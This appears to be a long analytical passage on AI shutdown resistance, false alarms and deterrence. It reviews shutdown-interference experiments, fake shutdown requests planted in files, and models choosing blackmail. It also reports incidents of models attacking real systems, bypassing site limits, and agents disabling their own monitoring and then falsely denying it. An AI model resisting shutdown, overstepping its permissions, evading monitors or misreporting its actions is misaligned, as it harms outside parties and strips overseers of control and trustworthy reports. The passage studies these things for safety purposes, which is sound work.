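In 2025, the research group Palisade Research reported a simpler kind of resistance. It gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models interfered with the shutdown and kept working. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that the study eventually covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, and that the highest rate of interference for any model was 97%.

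One possible explanation was that the models wanted to survive. Another was that their instructions conflicted, since the user had asked them to finish the problems and then announced a shutdown that would prevent it. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested the second explanation by changing the instructions and running Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version.

The table combines DeepMind's results for Gemini with Palisade's for two other models, as reported in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The final figure for OpenAI's o3 also comes from DeepMind. The 88–95% range is for o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5 together.

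| Model | No instruction to allow shutdown | Told to allow shutdown | Told that shutdown has priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% did not comply at once | 16% | 0% |
| o3 | 88–95% resisted | 2% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 88–95% resisted | 72% | 2% |

The Gemini figures look worse than they are because DeepMind counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to submit answers early or save work. Palisade counted only successful interference, and by that measure Gemini had resisted less than o3.

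DeepMind then told Gemini that its operators would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. It still complied in all 1,000 runs. In another version, the shutdown came only after the model had submitted its answers, and again it always complied. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each version. A small replication published by BlueDot found the same pattern. o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs despite being told to allow the shutdown, but in none of another 100 runs with DeepMind's clearer wording.

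This is strong evidence that conflicting instructions caused most of the resistance in these models. The evidence is weaker for Grok 4, which DeepMind did not test. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs after Palisade made clear that it should allow the shutdown even if its task was unfinished. The rate fell to 2% only when the instructions put shutdown above everything else.

BlueDot notes that Palisade also saw more resistance when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which sets a model's general rules, than when it was in the user's message. A company would naturally put a standing rule about shutdown in the system prompt.

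A commenter on DeepMind's post objected that unclear instructions do not explain the models' reasoning for resisting shutdown. The models had worked out that a shutdown would stop them from finishing their task, which is true of almost any task. Clear instructions outweighed that reasoning in this experiment, but the commenter argued that they might not in a more capable AI. One of the researchers replied that a model following its instructions would behave the same way, so the experiment was not evidence of a general drive to survive.

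The researcher is right about this experiment, but the commenter's concern applies to any AI with a long and important task. An AI might interfere with its off-switch because it wants to finish its work or because it wants to survive. If it only wants to finish, operators can calm it by letting it finish or telling it that the work no longer matters. Neither will help if it wants to survive. A duty manager who sees the interference may have no way to tell which motive is behind it.

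DeepMind also found that some models may not have taken the shutdown seriously. In a third of the runs where Gemini did not comply at once, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. There were fewer failures when it had been told to allow a shutdown, but it considered this possibility in 89% of them. An AI could therefore resist a real shutdown because it mistakes the order for part of a game, while its operators take the resistance for a revolt.

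### Checking whether a shutdown order is real

Later tests gave models a way to settle such doubts. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) inserted a shutdown request at various points in recordings of AI systems doing programming work. Seven recent models could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8% and 3.6% of cases on two sets of benchmark tasks, and in 1.4% of cases on conversations with real developers.

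The researchers also sent requests without a signature. In another test, they planted a fake request, which the model was supposed to ignore, in a file or search result that it read while working. The table shows the results for the benchmark with the most non-compliance.

| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Stopped for a fake request, no signature |
|---|---|---|---|
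| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Without signatures, the models faced much the same trade-off as people choosing a shutdown trigger. Gemini obeyed nearly every genuine request but also most of the fakes. Fable 5 ignored almost all the fakes but also nearly a quarter of the genuine requests. When a signature was available, Fable 5 always stopped. Biyani and colleagues did not include fake requests in that version, but a forged order should fail the signature check. At little expense, a company could sign its shutdown orders to prevent an outsider from provoking a conflict with a forged one.

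A signature does not help if the model fails to check it or has another reason to continue. The model called the request suspicious in 39% of the failures on this benchmark, but it asked for a check in few of those cases. On another benchmark, Kimi was ordered to stop because its budget was running out, and it treated this as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

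In the developer conversations, 61% of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. In nearly a fifth of these failures, the model agreed to stop but then chose the action for postponing. This was apparently a harmless mistake, but the scoring rules counted it as non-compliance. Most of the requests were also only to end a task, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would act if it expected permanent deletion.

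### Reading too much into what models do

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that researchers often make mistakes of this kind. It compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers lived with their animals, interpreted their signs generously and collected impressive anecdotes. Their work lost credibility after the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of the chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted his signs.

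Summerfield and colleagues see four similar problems in research on AI: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, weak theory, and language that attributes beliefs and intentions to models without good reason. For example, people often repeat the story that GPT-4 hired an online worker and falsely claimed to be blind. They less often mention that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing for the model.

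They raise a similar objection to the shutdown tests. If a model told to recommend one dessert learns that another is better and wavers between the two, nobody thinks it is dangerous. A model told both to finish a task and to shut down may be wavering in the same way, but the story makes it sound like a struggle for survival. They compare the model in the blackmail scenario to an actor, who may play a gangster convincingly without being likely to behave like one offstage.

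Later work answers part of this criticism. DeepMind's experiment included the controls that Summerfield and colleagues wanted, and mostly supported their suspicion. Lynch and colleagues publish their transcripts, report how often each behaviour occurred in 20 runs per model, and warn that they searched for scenarios that would produce failures. The comparison with an actor is harder to dismiss, and Kutasov and colleagues partly support it by explaining the blackmail as the models continuing a story. But unlike an actor, an AI that slips into a role while connected to a company's email can send a real threat, so its behaviour is dangerous even if it has no lasting wish to survive.

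Reading too much into these tests could cause needless shutdowns. In the earlier detector example, a single alarm was enough to justify a shutdown once the company's estimate of the chance of a takeover attempt rose tenfold. Alarming reports could cause such a rise even if the AI had not changed. But dismissing every worrying result as role-play could lead the company to ignore a real attempt.

A model's own explanation can also mislead people. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied the written reasoning of four models that had chosen blackmail. It repeatedly regenerated the reasoning from different points to test the effect of leaving out a particular statement. Removing statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" made almost no difference to the outcome. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect. The paper concludes that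 the statements about survival were mostly justifications added afterwards. A survival motive could still influence a model without appearing in its reasoning, so the experiment gives stronger reason to distrust those sentences than to doubt the motive.

An AI used to interpret another model's behaviour can also mislabel it. Lynch and colleagues gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which a model had refused its operator's instructions, usually for ethical reasons. They told the judges that labelling a transcript non-compliant would help train future models not to refuse. Claude Mythos Preview wrongly labelled the refusals compliant in 86% of its answers. A stricter definition of compliance reduced this to 7%, mainly because the model then often declined to give a label.

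A monitor might be biased in the same way if its input indicates that its alarm will shut down another AI. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all the models tested sometimes acted to protect another model, at rates of up to 99% when the other model had been cooperative. Such a monitor would raise fewer alarms, but some of those it withheld would have been warranted.

### What a staged shutdown can show

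The rates in these experiments are poor forecasts of how often an AI would resist in a real standoff. They change with the wording, the story and the training, and researchers often choose a scenario because it produces failures. Comparisons between versions of the same test are more useful, since the versions share most of their artificial features. In the clearest of these comparisons, models resist less when they know shutdown has priority, can verify the order, or have another way to raise a concern.

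If a model complies in all 1,000 runs of a test, its true rate of resistance could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. The rate could be higher if the model recognises tests and behaves differently outside them.

As with the simulated nuclear crises, a better test for false alarms would vary the strength of the evidence and include both real and false warnings. The AI could wait, ask for an explanation or act against its operators. Researchers could then see whether a signed message or a promise to restart the AI made it less likely to act against its operators.

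Frequent staged shutdowns could weaken deterrence, however. Models may learn from published tests that people often invent threats to see how an AI reacts. An AI that mistakes a real threat for another test has less reason to be deterred by it, and might resist boldly because it expects no consequences. Models could also stop believing reassurances if they learn that researchers invent those too.

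As in Payne's games, no person in these experiments had to decide, with little time and incomplete information, whether the model's behaviour was an attack or a misunderstanding.

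## How people act on uncertain warnings: exercises and surveys

In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, which involves a fictional AI, players acting as senior American officials have to respond to a deadly cyberattack before they know who is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions that RAND ran over two months from spring 2025.

### An attack with no known culprit

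Each session lasted about two hours and had 11 to 14 players. They played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. In the first turn, a cyberattack had struck self-driving cars, drones, robots, and the controls of water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

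In the first turn, the players' choices depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they saw the attack as an act of war that called for a show of force around Taiwan. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They could not both confront China and cooperate closely with it. A group that acted on a suspicion of China would have antagonised a country whose help it needed a week later.

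Smith and colleagues' account suggests that most groups leaned towards a partial shutdown, though they do not report how many players wanted to act at once and how many wanted to wait. In every session, players wanted to switch off machines that might be infected and disconnect critical infrastructure. They doubted that the government could shut down everything and did not know what the attempt would do to the economy, so they asked for ways to switch off only the riskiest systems. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines. Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

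Uncertainty about further attacks made the players more willing to take precautions, even disruptive ones. The American officers of 1979 and 1980 responded to uncertainty by checking their sensors, but they faced no casualties. The players knew that 26 people had died, and were unsure only who had killed them and what would happen next. The exercise is therefore weak evidence about how officials would treat an alarm that might be false. The scenario may also have given players the idea of shutting down digital systems, because in it the government was already considering doing so.

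In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the AI. Their suggestions ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics. Players also wanted to know the AI's motives and whether an AI's attack was deliberate or accidental. The AI in the scenario never communicated, so the exercise could not show whether an explanation would have changed anyone's mind. In two sessions, players disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that this would wreck systems the country needed and escalate the conflict. An AI might be unable to tell a frightened crowd from a government-ordered attack.

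The groups were small, and players faced no consequences for bad decisions. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND or other research organisations, and only seven were current or former senior officials of the rank they were playing. Later exercises included more officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials, but the attackers in that scenario were criminals misusing an AI model. The exercise in *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, comes closer to a possible false alarm. Players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company and, later, signs of foreign interference.

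### What a drastic response would cost if the alarm were false

Cutting one AI off from its servers mostly hurts its owner and customers, but stopping an AI that has spread around the world could hurt nearly everyone. Vermeer (*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, 2025) considers shutting down the whole internet, on which payments, industrial controls, traffic systems, public safety and the armed forces all depend. Vermeer expects massive economic harm and significant harm to people's well-being. The extent would depend on which services failed and for how long.

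People might have time to reverse some kinds of internet shutdown. One method is to disable the central servers of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numerical addresses that computers use. Many networks keep their own copies of these addresses, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. If people discovered within an hour that the alarm was false, they could in principle restore the servers before most users noticed. But a capable AI might use the numerical addresses directly, in which case the shutdown would harm people more than it harmed the AI.

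Nobody could reverse an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions high above the Earth. Vermeer estimates that it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse. The pulse could do enormous damage to the power grid, but how many computers inside buildings it would destroy is uncertain. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the launches for a first strike and retaliate, so a false alarm about an AI could start a nuclear war between countries that had no quarrel with each other.

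The earlier rule for when to shut down an AI assumed that a shutdown always works. Suppose instead that a drastic response has a probability s of stopping a real takeover, and causes a loss F whether or not the takeover is real. If P is the chance that the threat is real and M is the loss from an unchecked takeover, people should respond only when PsM > F, or

P > F / (sM).

If M is 100 times F and the response has only a 10% chance of working, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%. If a pulse would do a quarter as much harm as the takeover and had a one-in-five chance of stopping it, the threshold would be 125%, so the pulse would be a mistake even if the threat were certain. Vermeer's analysis leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. These would do far less damage, but they would work only while the AI was still in a few known places.

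### Threats that a computer would carry out

An opponent may doubt a nuclear threat if carrying it out would badly harm the side that made it. One possible solution is to hand the decision to a machine. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether people find nuclear threats more believable when a computer would carry them out.

Members of the British public took part in two experiments, in September 2023 and February 2024, and Members of Parliament (MPs) took part in a third in October 2024. All participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and that President Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's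 early-warning sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

In the first experiment, the automated version said explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence and its counterpart in the other version from the later experiments to make the contrast less stark. Each member of the public read only one version, but there were so few MPs that each read both, in random order. The table shows how automating the threat changed people's answers.

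| | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO intervenes | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for intervening anyway | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Expected chance of mistaken nuclear use if NATO stays out | Up just over 13 points | Up | No significant change |

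In the 2023 experiment, 20% of people strongly opposed intervening when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was ordinary. But between 42% and 47% still supported intervening, depending on the version. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automated threats to have a drawback for Russia, which was greater British support for military spending and for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons, but automation did not significantly increase support for either.

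They treat the first row of the table as a measure of credibility. But deterrence depends on the gap between the expected risk from intervening and the expected risk from staying out. In 2023, automation raised the risk from staying out slightly more, so the gap did not grow, yet people became more reluctant to intervene. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident may itself encourage people to back down. That reaction is understandable, but backing down does not protect against an accident that could happen either way.

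The MPs' answers are harder to explain. Automation changed neither of their risk estimates but made them less willing to intervene, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment tested neither explanation. With only 117 respondents, it could also have missed a modest change in the risk estimates.

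MPs are closer to power than the general public, but in a real crisis the prime minister and a few advisers would probably decide. They would have specialist advice and might suspect that the automated system was a bluff. The survey removed that doubt by stating that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call automated launch incredibly dangerous, although they expect some governments to find it tempting. They cite the flight-control software that caused fatal crashes of Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019, and the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. The market recovered, but the destruction of a city could not be reversed. They also warn that hackers could try to start a war by deceiving a launch system. An article on the website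 War on the Rocks adds that automated systems often lack the understanding of context that Petrov used in 1983, and that putting a person in the loop is not enough to make them safe.

### Would an automatic shutdown be more believable too?

The experiments are more relevant to an AI threatening people than to people threatening an AI, because humans decided whether to back down. The results suggest that if an AI arranged an automatic reprisal for its own shutdown, some people would become more reluctant to shut it down, but many would still do it. They also suggest that people would be more afraid of the AI causing a disaster by mistake.

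It is much less clear how an AI would respond to an automatic shutdown threat. Automation would not strengthen deterrence if it raised the AI's expected risk of shutdown equally for good and bad behaviour. An AI might react with the same general caution as the survey respondents, but these experiments do not show that it would.

Automation may also add less credibility to the threat of an ordinary shutdown than to a nuclear threat. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automated nuclear threats are more believable because a computer would launch even if doing so were suicidal. Switching off one AI is not suicidal, so the AI could reasonably believe that people would do it, even if a company might hesitate because of the lost income or because the alarm is probably false. An internet shutdown would harm people far more, so the AI would have more reason to doubt that people would order one. Automation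 would therefore add the most credibility to threats of the responses that would do the most damage in a false alarm.

Fear of losing control could still persuade people to automate their response to warnings. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that countries are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear systems if they are confident that their weapons would survive a first strike. For the same reason, a company that expected an AI to disable the off-switch within seconds would be tempted to let a machine decide when to use it. A switch the AI could not reach would reduce that temptation, because people would have time to check the alarm.

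### Trusting a warning system too much or too little

Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person questions the machine. Horowitz describes experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people monitored a system with or without help from a very reliable but imperfect computer. The people without the computer did better. Those with it missed events it did not point out, and followed its bad advice even when it contradicted their training and completely reliable instruments.

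Someone monitoring an AI could miss a warning or shut the system down needlessly. Too much trust in the detector makes both mistakes more likely, so adjusting the trigger's sensitivity cannot fix the problem. Horowitz gives an example from 2003, when Patriot missile crews fired on their own side because they wrongly trusted the system to tell friend from foe.

People can also trust a good system too little. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better designs that were available. In a more recent survey, soldiers on the ground who needed air support preferred an aircraft with a pilot aboard to a drone, even when both had the same capabilities. The cry-wolf effect could similarly lead an AI company's staff to ignore a reliable detector because the one it replaced gave too many false alarms.

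Horowitz suggests that people often expect too much of a new technology at first, then trust it too little after it disappoints them, and finally learn what it can do. These three stages are a conceptual model rather than a measured pattern, and Horowitz notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, had no early hype. The last stage may be especially hard to reach with AI monitors. People learn how far to trust a system by using it, but companies replace AI models so often that staff may have to start again before they finish learning.

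Training can help prevent overconfidence in AI. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge or experience of AI tended to trust it too much. But Horowitz suggests that trusting a missile detector slightly too little could help guard against automation bias. Slight distrust of a warning would also be useful when deciding whether to delete an AI. It would be less useful when deciding whether to pause one briefly, because the extra doubt could give a misaligned AI time to escape.

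### The missile alert in Hawaii

Role-play and surveys cannot show what people do when they believe they are in danger, but a false alarm in Hawaii provided a natural test. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones, televisions and radios across the state carried a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way, that people should take shelter immediately, and that this was not a drill.

Two minutes before Hawaii's false missile alert, a supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency started an unannounced drill during a change of shift. MPR News (2018) reports that the drill message wrongly included the words "This is not a drill." A warning officer who missed or misunderstood the signs that it was a test believed the threat and sent the alert deliberately, rather than by choosing the wrong menu item. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert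 cites human error*, the agency did not require a second officer to confirm the alert.

The US military's Pacific Command quickly established that there was no missile, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports, but most of the public had no way of knowing this. The Federal Communications Commission's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* found that the agency took 13 minutes to announce the mistake on social media and 38 minutes to send a correction through the system that had carried the alert. The people who knew the alert was false had no fast, reliable way to tell everyone who had received it, whereas in the American nuclear alarms, the officers who doubted the data were already on a call with the others who had received it.

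During Hawaii's false missile alert, so many people called 911 that many calls did not connect, according to *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*, from NPSTC, a council of public-safety communications groups. McGinnis (2018), an FCC official, told a Senate committee in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that the alert had caused widespread panic. The overloaded lines do not prove this, because callers may have been calmly trying to check the warning. *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) examines Twitter posts made during and after the alert. The posts show what some people wrote, but they are weaker evidence of what most people did.

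The public in Hawaii also had no way to retaliate, though frightened people could hurt themselves or block the phone lines. The alert therefore gives little indication of whether a frightened public would attack an AI or demand that officials do so. A false missile warning also becomes less believable with time, because a missile that has not arrived after an hour is not coming. A warning that an AI has copied itself to an unknown server has no such time limit, because the copy might be waiting.

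Much like the people of Hawaii, the AI in the freight example has an alarming signal and no contact with the people who know it is harmless. A company could prepare a signed all-clear message in advance and send it by the same route as the order that caused the alarm. Any rule that several people must agree to a shutdown should also apply during drills.

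## Real incidents of misread signals involving AI

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), US forces planned to intercept the ship, armed personnel prepared to board it, and military aircraft were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked into the report more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

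The standoff was between two states, and the AI produced the false alarm but was not one of the parties. The episode is therefore evidence about how people handle a false alarm from an AI.

### How a chatbot's mistake became an intelligence report

An analyst had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, which came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, a format military officials trust, and sent it out.

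The format probably made the mistake more convincing, much as the format of NORAD's filler messages did in 1980. A report that draws on two kinds of intelligence can also make it seem that two sources agree. If a chatbot misreads a manifest and then interprets everything else in that light, the apparent agreement comes from a single error.

Lillis and Cohen do not report how long the error lasted, but the officials in 2026 checked the origin of the report only when the boarding was about to begin. The officers at NORAD compared the alarm with their sensors within minutes. A ship is much slower than a missile, so the officials probably had time to check before anyone took off.

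It is harder to judge how close the two countries came to fighting. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but the account rests on four anonymous sources, and only two of them described preparations to board. The Pentagon did not comment. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Even after a boarding, a war would have required China to respond with force and both governments to keep escalating. Still, Chinese leaders would have had little reason to believe that a chatbot was to blame for the boarding. In Payne's simulated crises, players took their opponents' accidents for deliberate moves.

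Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that their letter also covered a strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting system reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. The senators wanted standards that would keep every AI-generated error out of finished intelligence, which no standard can guarantee. A more realistic rule would require each report to mark claims that came from a chatbot, and require someone to check them against the original documents before forces move.

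The US military has no common rule of this kind. Officials told Lillis and Cohen that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

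Officers could also come to trust digital information too little. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, has warned that hostile groups with simple AI tools are eroding leaders' confidence in such information (Defense One, 2026).

The same kind of mistake could affect nuclear warning. Under a rule like the one Bruce Blair described at NORAD, a chatbot's mistake could count as one of the two sources needed for high confidence in an attack. A fail-safe review looks for ways that a nuclear system could lead to a launch by mistake, so it should examine how AI shapes the intelligence that leaders receive, as well as whether AI controls any weapons.

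### A false tip about unsolved murders

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed such cases in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

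The tip was one of several unintended actions on real websites. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions in tests and internal use. An AI can therefore raise an alarm without having detected any threat, by submitting a form it should have left alone.

Marking the tip as spam prevented harm in this case, but it is a poor safeguard. If AI systems sent the police many false tips, the cry-wolf effect could lead officers to ignore genuine ones.

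The delay is more worrying than the tip. Hawaii's officials were slow to correct their missile alert, but they knew they had sent it, whereas Anthropic did not know about its model's message and so could not correct it. If the recipient had been a government on alert, or another AI, two months would have been far too long. A company could shorten the delay by keeping a separate record of everything its models send to outside systems, and by labelling those messages so that the recipient knows whom to ask.

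### Real attacks in a supposed simulation

Other Claude models carried out real attacks while their instructions described an exercise. This is the opposite of the mistake people make when they take an exercise for an attack.

An outside partner built cybersecurity tests for Anthropic, but a misunderstanding between the two left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* lists some of the results: Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, an internal research model attacked other organisations' systems, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic notified everyone affected.

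To the owner of that website, this was a real attack by an AI, and an owner who already feared an AI uprising would have had good evidence for one. Better sensors would have confirmed the attack but would not have shown that the AI's instructions described the target as imaginary. Only Anthropic and its partner could have explained this, and they first had to discover the faulty connection.

The faulty connection does not fully explain what the models did. When Anthropic later edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged that real harm had become more likely. An AI may therefore need both accurate information about its situation and a firm rule to stop when it is unsure whether a target is real.

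Anthropic called the actions misaligned but narrow in scope. The models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises, never hid what they were doing, and in some cases tried to stop the task. This makes a takeover attempt an unlikely explanation. But this evidence was in the transcripts, so someone watching only the attacked website would not have seen it.

### Two agents that weakened their own monitoring

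On 20 October 2026 OpenAI described two recent cases in which the evidence was much harder to interpret. AI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company thought this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were too determined to finish their work, but had no satisfying explanation.

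Bayes' rule shows why such a case is difficult. Suppose that before the incident there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that an agent was attempting a takeover. Suppose also that an agent attempting a takeover would weaken its monitoring half the time, while a harmless but over-persistent one would do so in one task out of 1,000. Once the agent weakens its monitoring, the chance that it is attempting a takeover rises to 4.8%. If ignoring a real attempt would be 100 times as bad as a needless shutdown, the company should shut the agent down, even though the shutdown would be needless about 95% of the time.

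The false denial could be stronger evidence of a takeover attempt. If an agent attempting a takeover would lie about the monitoring nine times as often as an over-persistent one, the chance that this agent was attempting one rises to 31%. But training may have taught agents to report that all is well regardless of what happened, in which case both kinds might lie equally often and the denial would not help tell them apart. All these numbers are invented, and OpenAI would have had to estimate the real ones from a handful of cases.

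OpenAI could help separate the two explanations by giving copies of the agent some tasks that monitoring obstructs and some that it doesn't. An over-persistent agent should interfere with monitoring mainly when it obstructs the task, while an agent with something to hide would have reason to interfere in both cases. However, an agent that recognised the test might behave well throughout.

In the meantime, leaving the agents running as before would be risky, because they had shown they could weaken the monitoring meant to catch them. Restoring the monitoring and putting it out of the agents' reach would make sense under either explanation, much like the steps players in RAND's exercise looked for when they did not know who had attacked.

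### Responses short of a shutdown

Anthropic responded fairly mildly to its incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts behaviour into categories) that looks for models that aggressively probe a test environment, try to escape it or unexpectedly gain internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

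This looks proportionate. A false alarm ruins one test run, which the company can repeat, while a missed warning could allow harm to an outside organisation. Because the classifier acts before the harm occurs, it can be quite sensitive without a severe penalty behind it. The main drawback is probably that alerts take up the attention of the people who receive them. The classifier might also miss an incident like the Philadelphia tip, because a model that has permission to use the web and fills in the wrong form has neither escaped nor gained unexpected access.

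Anthropic also searched the transcripts of recent internal evaluations. It found no case of a model breaking through to outside resources when Anthropic's own tools were used to isolate it. It did find configuration mistakes that models had made use of, but none of these compromised outside systems. Fixing such mistakes takes little effort and does not require knowing what a model intended.

In October, Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This seems reasonable even though the company called the impact of the incidents minimal. It had just learned that a false report could go unnoticed for two months, so it could not be sure that it knew of every incident, and the suspension was easy to reverse.

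A less visible drawback of the suspension is that tests on an imitation of the internet reveal less about how a model behaves on the real one, and a model may detect the imitation and behave better than it otherwise would. A long suspension could therefore prevent accidents during testing but make missed warnings more likely after release. The suspension also covered only evaluations, although Southern reports that some of the incidents happened during internal use.

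OpenAI went further when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

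OpenAI lost at least some of the income the model would have earned, and its customers had a short wait until GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Holding back a model that might have gone to millions of people seems reasonable despite those losses, even if the test results later turned out to be misleading. It is also much easier to hold back a model before release than to withdraw one that businesses already depend on, so the decision is only weak evidence of whether OpenAI would switch off a system like the freight scheduler in the earlier example.

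A possible drawback for deterrence is that later models that want to be released will have a reason to hide their faults if they learn that poor alignment test results keep a model from release. OpenAI could reduce that incentive by relying on evidence that a model cannot easily control, such as records from outside systems.

### Incidents that nobody reports

Both companies choose which incidents to publish and when. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), and most dated from May or June. Agents may have behaved worse in those months, or OpenAI may have searched that period more thoroughly. Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish more often. The number of known incidents could then rise even if Anthropic's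 models improved.

Four models in 481 million transcripts is not a useful failure rate, because in most of those transcripts the model probably had no chance to attack a real system. A useful rate would compare the number of attacks with the number of times a model had a similar opportunity.

Secrecy limits the record of military incidents even further. The public learned about the Chinese ship only because people spoke anonymously to CNN months later. The senators asked investigators to find out whether AI-assisted targeting had led to other serious, undisclosed failures.

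None of these incidents involved an AI able to retaliate. In the cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with other agents. OpenAI could investigate its two agents without fearing a reprisal. The companies could therefore take their time, and a mistaken restriction would have wasted some work and money. Investigating an AI that could strike back would be more dangerous, since it might see the loss of its internet access as the first step towards deletion.
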